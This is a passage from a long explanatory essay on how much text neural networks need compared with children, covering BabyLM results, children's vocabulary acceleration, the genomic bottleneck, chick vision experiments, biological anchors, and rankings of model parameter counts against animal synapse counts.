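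Entrants may train a network on the same text more than once. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that training on a thousand-word article ten times uses only a thousand words of text but counts as ten thousand words of exposure. Since 2025, the rules have limited total exposure to ten times the text limit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for this rule: children do not hear everything hundreds of times, and in 2024 the entrants who used more computing power tended to do better. Repetition makes the networks less like children, but it adds no new text, so it doesn't affect how much text is enough.

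The source of the text can matter more. The 2024 winner was trained partly on Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a large language model. That model had learned from far more than 100 million words, and its texts pass on some of what it learned. Counting only the words in the winner's training data therefore understates how much text contributed to its abilities.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A network gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people agree with the test's answers about 90% of the time.

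In the 2025 round, no entry on the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But they were well behind both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, so their BLiMP scores reflect the limits of that test more than the entries' ability.

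They also score poorly on world knowledge. EWoK tests whether a network can tell plausible situations from implausible ones, and guessing scores 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5%, the highest at the time on the 100-million-word track. On the smaller track, a score of 52.9% ranked sixth among 127 entries.

The most important way these models fall short of general intelligence is in learning new tasks. Large language models can often do a task after seeing a few examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM entries this way, but found that the ability does not develop reliably with so little text. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For GLUE, entrants must instead train their networks further on up to 10,000 labelled examples per task,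 far more than a person would need.

More parameters would probably not help much. In *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), a network with 12 million parameters scored 71.2% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words. It reuses its layers several times, which adds computation but not parameters. The standard GPT-BERT scored 71.7% with 31 million parameters, and a version of GPT-2, an older design, scored 65.2% with 124 million.

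### Which grammar appears and which does not

Bazin and colleagues compared the grammar scores of networks from BabyLM and related research. The table gives some of their results. Guessing would score 50% on every test.

| Test | Network | Words of text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grammar (BLiMP) | GPT-2 | 10 million | 66% |
| Ordinary grammar (BLiMP) | GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| Ordinary grammar (BLiMP) | ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner | 10 million | 80% |
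| Ordinary grammar (BLiMP) | GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Rarer structures (PoSH-Bench) | GPT-2 | 10 million | 65% |
| Rarer structures (PoSH-Bench) | GPT-2 | 50 million | 69% |
| Choosing the right verb to form a question | Small transformer | 9.6 million | 26% |

Much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words. Networks that do well on a kind of grammar when trained on 100 million words usually do fairly well on it with 10 million, and extra text often helps little with the kinds they find hard. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that BabyLM networks also learn a wide range of fixed patterns, including difficult ones, that pair a form with a meaning.

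Forming questions is an example of what the networks don't learn. To turn "The dog that can't swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front: "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, would give "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules work for simple sentences like "The dog will bark", which are much more common in speech to children. The network in the last row of the table followed the correct rule in only 26% of cases, which suggests that it had learned the simpler rule rather than no rule at all.

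The same type of network scored only 31% on sentences with two gaps, such as "Which soup did you heat without tasting?" It scored 69% on a related structure, as in "Which soup did you heat and taste?"

Bazin and colleagues cite research that found children process grammar much like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. They conclude that no network trained on 100 million words or fewer performs consistently at a human level. In Wilcox (2025), the BabyLM organisers sound more optimistic, writing that networks can learn "robust linguistic generalizations" from a human-scale dataset. The two claims are compatible, since a network can generalise well about most grammar and still fail on questions.

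The kind of text seems to matter less than one might expect. GPT-2 scored 61% on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words, whether they came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. But on the rarer structures, a network trained on 10 million words of mostly spoken language scored 65%, and one trained on Wikipedia scored 49%. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent pattern across studies.

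### Training on one family's speech

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used transcripts of what individual children heard at home, whereas BabyLM's text is a mixture that no child has ever heard. The children, aged 6 to 36 months, wore cameras, and the researchers used the recordings from 20 families who spoke only English. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 tokens for one family to 725,000 for another, and totaled 2.8 million. The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-BERT on each family's transcripts, on several mixtures and on all of them together, starting each network from five different sets of random parameters.

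The grammar test used only words common in speech to children. Networks trained on data from a single family averaged 55% to 58%, and those trained on data from all 20 families scored 63% to 67%. Knowledge of word meanings improved less with the additional data. On EWoK and on a test of whether an invented kind of animal would share the properties of its larger group, scores stayed within one percentage point of guessing.

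These networks were trained on far less language than a child hears. At Frank's estimate of 561,000 words a month, the largest transcript equals less than six weeks of speech, and all 20 together equal about five months. To test the effect of more text, the team trained other networks on 10 to 200 million words of conversations GPT-4 had written between children and adults. Scores on all four tests rose steadily with each doubling of the text. This text may have been richer than real conversation, and it passes on some of what GPT-4 had learned.

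Networks trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. Feng and colleagues suggest that the quality of the speech matters, and looked for an explanation among 175 features of the transcripts, such as how strongly neighbouring words predict each other. Their evidence is weak. Retraining a network on the same transcript from different random parameters often changed its score by a similar amount, and with 175 features and only 25 sets of transcripts, some features would match the scores by chance. Several of the best predictors also mainly measured the amount of speech rather than its quality.

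The team also checked whether the words that networks predict poorly are the ones children learn late. The networks' predictions were no better than word frequency at estimating when children learn a word.

### Accelerating returns in children

A child and a network can receive the same total amount of language but learn from it at different rates. Frank compared these rates in an August 2026 study, using parents' vocabulary reports on 1,841 children. The reports came from five datasets, and each child's parents filled in a checklist at least three times, usually months apart.

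Frank describes each word as a bucket and each time the child hears it as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. The formula for the probability that a child says a word is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

where δ is the difficulty of the word and θ is the child's ability. At an age of t months, that ability is

θ = ξ + κ log(t/18) + log H

Here ξ is how efficiently the child learns, H is the number of waking hours in a month, and κ is the acceleration. The odds that the child says the word are therefore proportional to t^κ. If κ is 1, every drop is the same size. If κ is greater than 1, later drops are bigger, which is why Frank calls the model an "accelerating accumulator".

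In the largest English dataset, κ was 11.5. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a certain word at 20 months (odds of 1 to 9). At 24 months, 1.2 times that age, the odds are 1.2^11.5 ≈ 8 times as high, and the chance is about 47%. With κ = 1, it would be about 12%.

The estimates for the five datasets, from 10.6 to 13.3, hardly changed when Frank removed the easiest and hardest words or used different rules for excluding doubtful reports. A version with κ fixed at 1 fitted much worse and implied that children would not learn some words on the toddler checklist until about age 21.

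Frank then trained GPT-2 networks, each with 124 million parameters, on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversations with children, roughly as many words as a three-year-old has heard. For 609 words, Frank measured how much easier each became to predict as a network processed more text. Repeated passes over the same text could have distorted the result, so Frank also trained 180 separate networks on amounts of text from half a million to 24 million words. In both cases, κ was about 1. Each tenfold increase in text roughly halved the part of the networks' error that more text could remove, with no sign that later text was more useful than earlier text.

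The children's high κ does not by itself prove that they learn more from each hearing as they get older. Suppose a child starts to say a word after hearing it 50 times, and every hearing counts the same. The number of times children have heard the word by a certain age varies randomly, but usually only by about 14% (1/√50), so most children would start to say it within a narrow range of ages. Frank's formula would give a κ of about 11 for this word, even though the children's learning never sped up. The networks' scores have no such threshold, because a word becomes easier to predict gradually. Frank also applied the networks' curve-fitting method to the children's data and still found a high κ, but the problem remains because those data record only whether a child says a word.

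Children seem to hear later-learned words fewer times before first saying them, which is a better sign that word learning accelerates. If every hearing counted the same and all words were equally hard, the number of hearings would be the same for early and late words. But the checklist includes only words that toddlers commonly learn, so the rare words on it may be unusually easy.

The evidence is also only statistical, as Frank acknowledges, and depends on parents' reports. Nobody tested whether changing how children learn would make the acceleration disappear.

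The Russian news article *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that the vocabulary of a network trained on recordings of infants' surroundings grew at a pace that matched real children's. This does not necessarily contradict Frank, because a learner's vocabulary can grow faster and faster even if every hearing of a word counts the same. Many words may reach the number of hearings needed to learn them at about the same time.

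### Why children may learn more from each word

One possible explanation is that a child's brain matures, while a network's design stays the same throughout training. Frank and Zettersten (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, found that children get steadily better at recognising words up to the age of five, and that this improvement is closely linked to their vocabulary. But the link could run in either direction, since knowing more words may also make recognition faster.

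Deaf people who first encounter an accessible language after the age of 12 never learn its grammar as well as toddlers do, so a more mature brain is evidently not enough. In 2007 Jesse Snedeker and colleagues studied children whom American families had adopted from China at preschool age. The children started English with the same kinds of words as infants but learned them faster. Either their age or their experience of learning a first language could explain their speed.

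Second, children may learn how to learn. A child who knows "cup" and sees a cup next to an unfamiliar object can guess that a new word refers to the unfamiliar one. Networks trained in the ordinary way seem to develop this kind of skill only with far more text than a child hears. But in 2025 Wentao Wang and colleagues trained a small network specifically to use new words after seeing a few examples. With about as much language as a child hears, it did this about as well as a large model trained on far more text. This suggests that the training method, not just the amount of text, limits what ordinary networks learn.

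Conversation may also help. Mayer Martins and colleagues, who won BabyLM's 2025 track for learning from feedback, had a network write stories, which a larger model scored for readability, coherence and creativity. A network trained on 90 million words of text and then given a million words of input during this exercise scored better than one trained on 500 million words of text alone. In storytelling, the feedback made up for about 410 million fewer words of text, but most grammar scores did not change. The million words exclude the network's own output, which was 331,200 stories that all started from the same opening. The larger model provided both the feedback and the final scores, so the network may partly have learned to write what that model scores highly.

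Feedback and pictures have not yet given BabyLM entrants a general advantage. No entry that used feedback had beaten the best text-only networks, and no entry that used pictures had beaten the organisers' own networks, when the organisers merged the feedback and picture tracks into the main ones in 2026, partly because they had too few entries. Charpentier and colleagues point out that the image data the organisers supplied may have held entrants back.

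In earlier work from 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that it had linked some common words to objects, but the test did not measure grammar or reasoning.

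The design of the network has the clearest effect. ELC-BERT scored 80% on BLiMP with 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 75% with 100 million, so on this test a better design and training method more than made up for having a tenth of the text. Warstadt and colleagues found in the first round that changes to the architecture and the training objective were among the most reliable ways to improve. Design may not explain the whole gap between networks and children, since none of these networks matches a five-year-old.

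### Why failure does not set a lower bound

ELC-BERT scored 80% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 fell short of that score after training on 100 million. Researchers who had tested only GPT-2 might have overestimated how much text a network needs. When a network fails after training on a certain amount of text, the failure shows only that this network, trained in this way, needs more text or a different kind.

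Showing that 100 million words are too few for any system would require a different kind of argument. A system that starts with no knowledge cannot learn a fact from text that neither contains nor implies it. This may explain some of the low scores on EWoK, because people rarely tell children things they can see for themselves, such as that a cup falls when someone lets go of it. Missing information is a much less convincing explanation for the failures on questions, since children learn the correct rule from a similar amount of speech. Children may start with something that the networks lack, but that would not prove that no network could learn the rule from the same words.

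## What evolution and culture supply before a child learns

A human upbringing is not enough to give an ape human language. Kanzi, a bonobo, grew up among people who spoke to him every day. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported how he and a two-year-old girl responded to 660 spoken requests, many of them too unusual to carry out from habit. Kanzi carried out 72% correctly and the girl 66%. Most children speak in full sentences by age three or four, but no ape has got much further than Kanzi.

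Children must therefore bring something to language that the speech around them doesn't supply. Part of it may be brain size, since a bonobo's brain is about a third as large as a human's. But a child also starts with the results of evolution and learns from material that earlier generations prepared, so the figure of 100 million words understates what went into its intelligence. How much it understates depends on how much information evolution and culture can pass on.

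### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 750 megabytes.

*Lost in translation* points out that the human genome holds roughly as much information as a compact disc. That is far too little to list the brain's connections. Picking out one target among 86 billion neurons takes log₂(86 billion) ≈ 36 bits, so a list for 180 trillion synapses would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁵ bits, a million times what the genome holds. Because most synapses connect nearby neurons, an efficient code could shorten the list, but only by a factor of two or three.

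The human genome's usable capacity is probably much smaller than 750 megabytes. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the genome. That is about 60 megabytes, which must hold the instructions for the rest of the body as well as the brain.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". A genome that cannot list connections must contain rules for making them, and these rules can still produce specific skills. For example, a colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning.

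Children cannot get their knowledge of English from the genome. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit of information per letter. At that rate, the whole genome could hold about a billion words of perfectly compressed text, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 27 trillion words. If inheritance explains why children can learn from so little language, it must mainly make them better learners.

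### Squeezing a network through the bottleneck

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" can produce a network that already has a skill. They used a large artificial network to do a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a small one to serve as the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small network calculated the strength of their connection. The team trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections as closely as possible, and rebuilt the large network from the small one's output. For the digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times.

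The network for recognising digits had 636,010 parameters, 322 times as many as the 1,973 in its genome. A network built from this genome recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. A network for sorting photographs into ten categories, built from a genome 92 times smaller than itself, scored 76% at the start and 89% after full training. A network that played a simple video game kept nearly all its skill when built from a genome 3,500 times smaller.

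The results on learning are more mixed. The compressed photograph network started at a higher level than a random one, but then improved no faster than a random one would have from the same level. The digit genome slightly slowed a network's learning of a new task, recognising clothes. But the photograph genome helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original parameters did. In a simulation of a running animal, a compressed network adapted to stronger gravity much faster than an uncompressed one, which had learned tricks such as making the animal slide on its back.

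This method mostly produced ready-made skill, whereas a child, who is not born speaking, needs an inheritance that speeds up learning. It also saved no experience overall, because the team had to train the large network on the task repeatedly to obtain the genome. Later work has the same limit. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that small generating networks produced larger networks that did as well as directly trained ones on two tasks and had far more compressible connections. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) comes closer to what a child needs, because it compresses the rules for changing connections rather than the connections themselves.

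### A vast training run or a short recipe

Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of learning, with generations as its training steps, and an animal's lifetime as an inner loop. A network that starts with random parameters must learn in training what an animal gets from both loops. On this reading, a fair comparison would set a language model's training against a child's experience plus that of all its ancestors.

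Ajeya Cotra tried to put a number on the outer loop in a 2020 report on how much computation it might take to train an AI system that would transform the world. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them as simple as a tiny worm, with brains that performed about 10⁴ operations per second. Over the time since the first neurons, this gives

10²¹ × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations.

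The largest training runs of 2025 used about 10²⁶ operations, a quadrillion times fewer. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ by age 32.

In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) objects that Cotra's sum covers the animals' neurons but not the world they lived in, which a simulation would also have to compute. A commenter on Sempere's post replies that simple games played for an enormously long time might be enough. Sempere seems right about a literal rerun of evolution, because Cotra allows only 10,000 operations per second for the average animal, and even a crude simulation of the soil around a worm could take much more.

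But engineers have no reason to rerun evolution literally. Natural selection gains little information from each life, while the usual training methods calculate how to improve every parameter. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* also notes that Cotra's estimates assume the architectures and algorithms of 2020, so better ones would lower the estimates.

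10⁴¹ may not be an upper bound, even for a search as good as evolution's. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. The separate evolution of clever birds and apes suggests that the later steps were not flukes, but it isn't evidence about the steps before their last common ancestor.

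Cotra's genome estimate assumes a network that does as much computation per second as a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸ according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. It bases the parameter count on the genome because evolution adjusted genomes rather than synapses. But testing a genome takes a whole lifetime, so each training example requires a lot of computation, and Cotra's central estimate was still about 10³³ operations.

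The other reading is that the genome contains a fairly short recipe for a learner, and that engineers can write their own without repeating evolution's search. The wiring of the cortex gives this some support. Zador notes that the areas for sight and hearing are built much alike, as if one general circuit served both. He also notes that nobody has found a principle in the human brain that is absent from a mouse's. Gwern likewise doubts that evolution found an exceptional design in humans, whose brains look increasingly like enlarged primate brains.

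A short recipe can still be hard to find, but today's language models are evidence that finding a useful one takes fewer than 10⁴¹ operations, since they have broad abilities after far less training. However, they learn from text that people wrote, so they also benefit from evolution, through that text rather than through a genome.

### Chicks and networks with the same view

Experiments on vision can test more directly how much a learner must inherit, because researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees. Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and kept each one alone for a week in a chamber with a single virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. Chicks become attached to such an object and try to stay near it. In the second week, the chicks chose between their object and an unfamiliar one, shown from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new, and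 they usually recognised their own.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a virtual copy of the chamber and trained networks on what a moving animal would see there. Five learning methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. These networks were convolutional, meaning they detect the same small patterns all over an image. Transformers, which have no such built-in assumption about space, also matched or exceeded the chicks. Networks that learned by linking successive views tended to do well and badly at the same viewing angles as the chicks.

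The team used up to 80,000 images, which it equates with about four hours of a chick's life. This comparison makes the networks look more efficient than they were. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023), which used the same chambers, the transformers went through their images 100 times. For 80,000 images, that makes 8 million exposures, more than the roughly 3 million images a chick sees in its first week. For the main scores, the researchers also trained a final layer on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges, help the chicks did not get. With labels from only one range, the networks did worse but still beat chance.

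Even so, the experiment shows that a network can learn to recognise an object from a chick's surroundings without inheriting any knowledge of objects. It also shows that built-in structure can replace some learning. With only the final layer trained, a convolutional network with 10 layers scored 60.1% and one with 34 layers scored 76.1%. Engineers designed that structure, so it did not have to evolve.

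Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, measured this trade-off between structure and experience more closely. Except for very small ones, transformers trained in a one-object world learned to group new objects by shape instead of colour. Most transformers failed when the simulated animal could not turn its head or move smoothly from place to place. Convolutional networks still learned under these restrictions and failed only when the images came in random order.

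In tests on video from wearable cameras, the transformers learned shape only if the researchers removed or altered the colours in some images, or passed the video through an artificial retina that kept colour only near the centre, as a human eye largely does. A well-designed eye may therefore help an animal learn quickly.

Genes could also supply practice before birth. Waves of activity spread across an unborn animal's retina long before it sees anything. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated waves. The transformers' early layers became sensitive to edges and their later layers to shapes, as in newborn visual systems. This shows how a genome could shape a large network by generating suitable training data instead of describing the network's connections,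 though it doesn't prove that brains develop in the same way.

### An expectation that experience did not change

Some inherited expectations seem to resist contrary evidence. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times. In the test, all four still spent more time at the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world.

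The chicks may only have gone to the last place they saw the object. An earlier experiment makes that less likely, since most chicks also found an object after a screen had hidden it and carried it to one side. But those chicks had not grown up with teleporting objects. *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*, a blog post, suggests that the behaviour could come from a fixed brainstem routine that tracks where something important should be, rather than from a bias in how chicks learn. Four chicks and one kind of test are too little evidence to decide. Either way, an expectation like this reduces the experience a chick needs in a normal world but badly misleads it in an abnormal one.

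### What earlier generations supply

Children learn culture after birth, as part of their experience, but other people have already worked out much of what they learn. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a battery of tests, which Pika's team later adapted for ravens, to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as tracking hidden food, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as following a pointing finger or copying a solution, the children got 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. Human experimenters ran the tests, which may have favoured the children. Still, toddlers seem to be ahead mainly in learning from others.

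This advantage builds up when a problem has several steps. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees and of three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. One of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage after 30 hours, while at least two children had reached it in five of eight groups after two and a half hours. The children taught each other, copied each other and shared rewards, and those who received the most help got furthest.

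Culture also becomes easier to learn as it is passed on. In 2008 Simon Kirby and colleagues asked people to learn made-up names for moving coloured shapes, then gave each person's answers, mistakes included, to the next person as the language to learn. Over ten generations of learners, the random names became more regular and people made fewer errors. When the researchers removed duplicate names before passing the answers on, parts of words came to stand for colour or movement. Real languages have passed through far more learners, so children may need to hear few words partly because earlier learners have made their language easier to learn.

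However, this can't explain why children learn more than networks do from the same number of words, because BabyLM's networks also learn from languages that generations of speakers have shaped. Large models are trained on far more of human culture than any child encounters, including most of what people have published.

### One brain or many

If much of what people can do comes from other people, a single brain may be the wrong unit for measuring the scale of intelligence. Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had been eating a local fern, apparently without the preparation that makes it safe. They had ordinary human brains and an urgent problem, but no access to the knowledge that would have solved it.

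Larger groups may also maintain more knowledge. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. The sample is small, and similar comparisons elsewhere have not always found a link between population size and the number of tools.

The upper bound from one brain therefore applies to what a person can learn and work out with a culture's help. It doesn't show that a network of the same size could have invented that culture. About 117 billion people have ever lived, and at 10²⁴ operations each, their brains have performed at most about 10³⁵ operations. That is a very generous estimate of the computation needed to invent everything people know, since most of those lives were spent relearning what others already knew.

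Children still add structure to language beyond what they receive from others. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no shared sign language until new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. They began to create one, and younger children who joined in the 1980s made its grammar more systematic than the signing they had seen. Deaf children who grow up without other signers also invent gestures with some structure, but none has produced a full language alone.

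## Ranking neural networks against animal brains by synapse count

Synapses store most of what a brain gets from evolution, culture and its own experience, so people often judge the progress of artificial networks by matching a network's parameter count to an animal with about as many synapses. But even reliable counts predict ability poorly. A network with as many parameters as a mouse has synapses isn't necessarily about as capable as a mouse, and researchers can't rely on the ranking to predict the size at which networks would match people. The animal counts are also often guesses, and many developers keep the sizes of their networks secret.

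### From insect charts to Cotra's forecast

People ranked computers against animal brains before they ranked neural networks this way. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much calculation the human visual system does. He multiplied a million optic nerve fibres by a thousand layers of simple operations and ten images a second to get 10 billion operations per second. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later drew charts that placed computers on a scale from insects through mice to humans.

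In a 2016 textbook, Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville plotted the number of artificial neurons in well-known networks beside the number of real ones in a leech, a bee, a frog and other animals. The largest networks of the time had fewer neurons than a frog. At the observed rate of growth, networks would not reach the human number until at least the 2050s.

Cotra's 2020 report based a forecast on this kind of comparison. It argued that an AI model able to transform the world would need about as much computing power to run as a human brain, with a central estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second. Cotra then estimated what it would cost to train a model that large and when somebody could afford it, according to the summary in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*. As evidence that brains are a reasonable guide, Cotra pointed out that computer vision models were about as capable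 as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computing power.

Commentators still disagree about how well the argument has held up. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come from more computing power, as it has since 2020. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computing power general intelligence requires, which Cotra got "seriously wrong". Both could be right, since more computing power can drive progress even if the brain is a poor guide to how much general intelligence needs.

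### One bee per billion parameters

In 2023, a half-joking proposal on an internet forum introduced a unit for these rankings, the "beepower", equal to a billion parameters because a bee's forebrain has about a billion synapses. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, has 175 beepower, which ranks it level with a hedgehog or a quail. A human neocortex with 140 trillion synapses equals 140,000 beepower.

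The billion comes from a short calculation:

140,000 neurons × 7,000 synapses per neuron ≈ 1 billion synapses.

The 140,000 neurons are those of the mushroom bodies, used in the proposal as the bee's equivalent of a cortex. The figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron is the average for the human neocortex, and there is no reason to expect a bee's neurons to have as many.

A fruit fly is a much closer relative. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of one adult female, using electron microscope images. Software traced the neurons and detected the synapses, and scientists and volunteers corrected the tracing. The map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them, or about 390 per neuron. The software detected about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, or about 930 per neuron, but this total includes synapses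 that don't connect two reconstructed neurons.

The table shows what each ratio does to the bee and to two versions of GPT-3. The smaller version probably had 350 million parameters.

| Synapses per neuron | Synapses in the bee's forebrain | Small GPT-3, in bees | Full GPT-3, in bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (human neocortex) | 980 million | 0.4 | 180 |
| 930 (fly, all detected synapses) | 130 million | 2.7 | 1,300 |
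| 390 (fly, synapses in the wiring diagram) | 55 million | 6.4 | 3,200 |

The estimate for the bee's forebrain falls by a factor of 7 to 18, which moves the small GPT-3 from well below the bee to well above it. The neuron count is also doubtful. A honey bee has about a million neurons, a third of them in its two mushroom bodies, so the count of 140,000 may cover only one mushroom body. Including both would roughly double the forebrain figures.

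A billion synapses happens to be a reasonable estimate for the whole bee brain. A million neurons with 930 synapses each gives 930 million, close to the billion that Randolf Menzel and Martin Giurfa gave in 2001. The unit therefore still works if it stands for a whole bee, although the original calculation was wrong.

Dorkenwald and colleagues' figures for other complete wiring diagrams show why it is risky to apply one animal's ratio of synapses to neurons to another. The worm has 300 neurons and about 10,000 synapses, or about 33 per neuron. A newly hatched fly larva has 3,000 neurons and half a million synapses, or about 170 per neuron. The adult fly's ratio is more than twice the larva's, even though they are the same species.

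The ranking also depends on how a synapse is defined. In a fly, one release site often faces several receiving neurons, and Dorkenwald and colleagues count each link separately. Counting release sites instead would give a smaller number and rank every network higher relative to the fly.

### Where Kimi K3 would rank

Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is useful for testing these rankings because its size is public. According to Kimi (2026), the July 2026 launch announcement, it was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. If the human neocortex has 140 trillion synapses, K3 has

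2.8 trillion / 140 trillion = 2%

as many parameters. With the 165 trillion that Tang and colleagues' measurements imply, the share is 1.7%.

K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to Kimi's model card, most of them belong to 896 groups called experts, and K3 selects 16 of these groups per token. Together with the parameters it always uses, K3 has 104 billion active parameters, less than 0.1% of the neocortical synapse count.

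These two sizes correspond to very different animals. At 7,000 synapses per neuron, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters match a cortex with 400 million neurons. In 2017 Débora Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found about 250 million cortical neurons in a cat and an average of about 530 million in two dogs, so by total parameters K3 ranks between a cat and a dog. Its active parameters match 15 million neurons, about as many as in a mouse's cortex.

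The total is probably the fairer number to compare with synapses, since a count of synapses also includes those that are idle at any given moment. For Cotra's comparison of computing power, the active parameters matter more. A network needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so at 50 tokens a second K3 performs roughly

2 × 104 billion × 50 ≈ 10¹³ operations per second.

This figure is a thousandth of Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model and a hundredth of Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain. It leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, and it would rise in proportion to the speed at which K3 is run.

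### How large is GPT-5.5?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so anyone who ranks them has to estimate their parameter counts. These estimates can be unreliable, as they are for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates size from knowledge of obscure facts. A model can't work out the year in which a minor university opened, so it must have stored the answer, and a given number of parameters can store only so much. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, tested open models of known size and fitted a line:

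score = α × log₁₀(number of parameters) + β.

A closed model's score then gives its size. In the first version of the paper, GPT-5.5 came out at 9.7 trillion parameters.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis for *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems. One was with the questions, 131 of which they flagged as ambiguous or wrong. For example, a question asking which country Cape Simpson is in accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

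The other problem was in the scoring. A right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and an admission of ignorance scored zero. Small models guess a lot, so their average on hard questions was often negative. Li's code replaced these negative averages with zero, although the paper said it did not. This inflated small models' scores and flattened the line, so a given difference in score implied a larger difference in size. A model that scored 0.1 higher than another was estimated to be about 4.8 times as large with the replacement and about 2.3 times as large without it.

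After both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence warn against treating this as the true size, and see the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices. Li agreed in a reply, listing estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under different scoring rules and conceding that it would not be honest to give a single number. The revised paper, which no longer penalises wrong answers, puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

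Even that range may be too narrow, because only two of the open models used to fit the line had more than a trillion parameters. The method also treats refusals to answer as a lack of knowledge. It estimates about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, but Li attributes the drop to the newer model's more frequent refusals.

The range for GPT-5.5 on the animal scale runs from slightly below a cat to above a macaque, again assuming 7,000 synapses per neuron. We couldn't learn much about GPT-5.5 from a ranking this vague even if rank and ability were closely related.

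### A bee and a network on the same task

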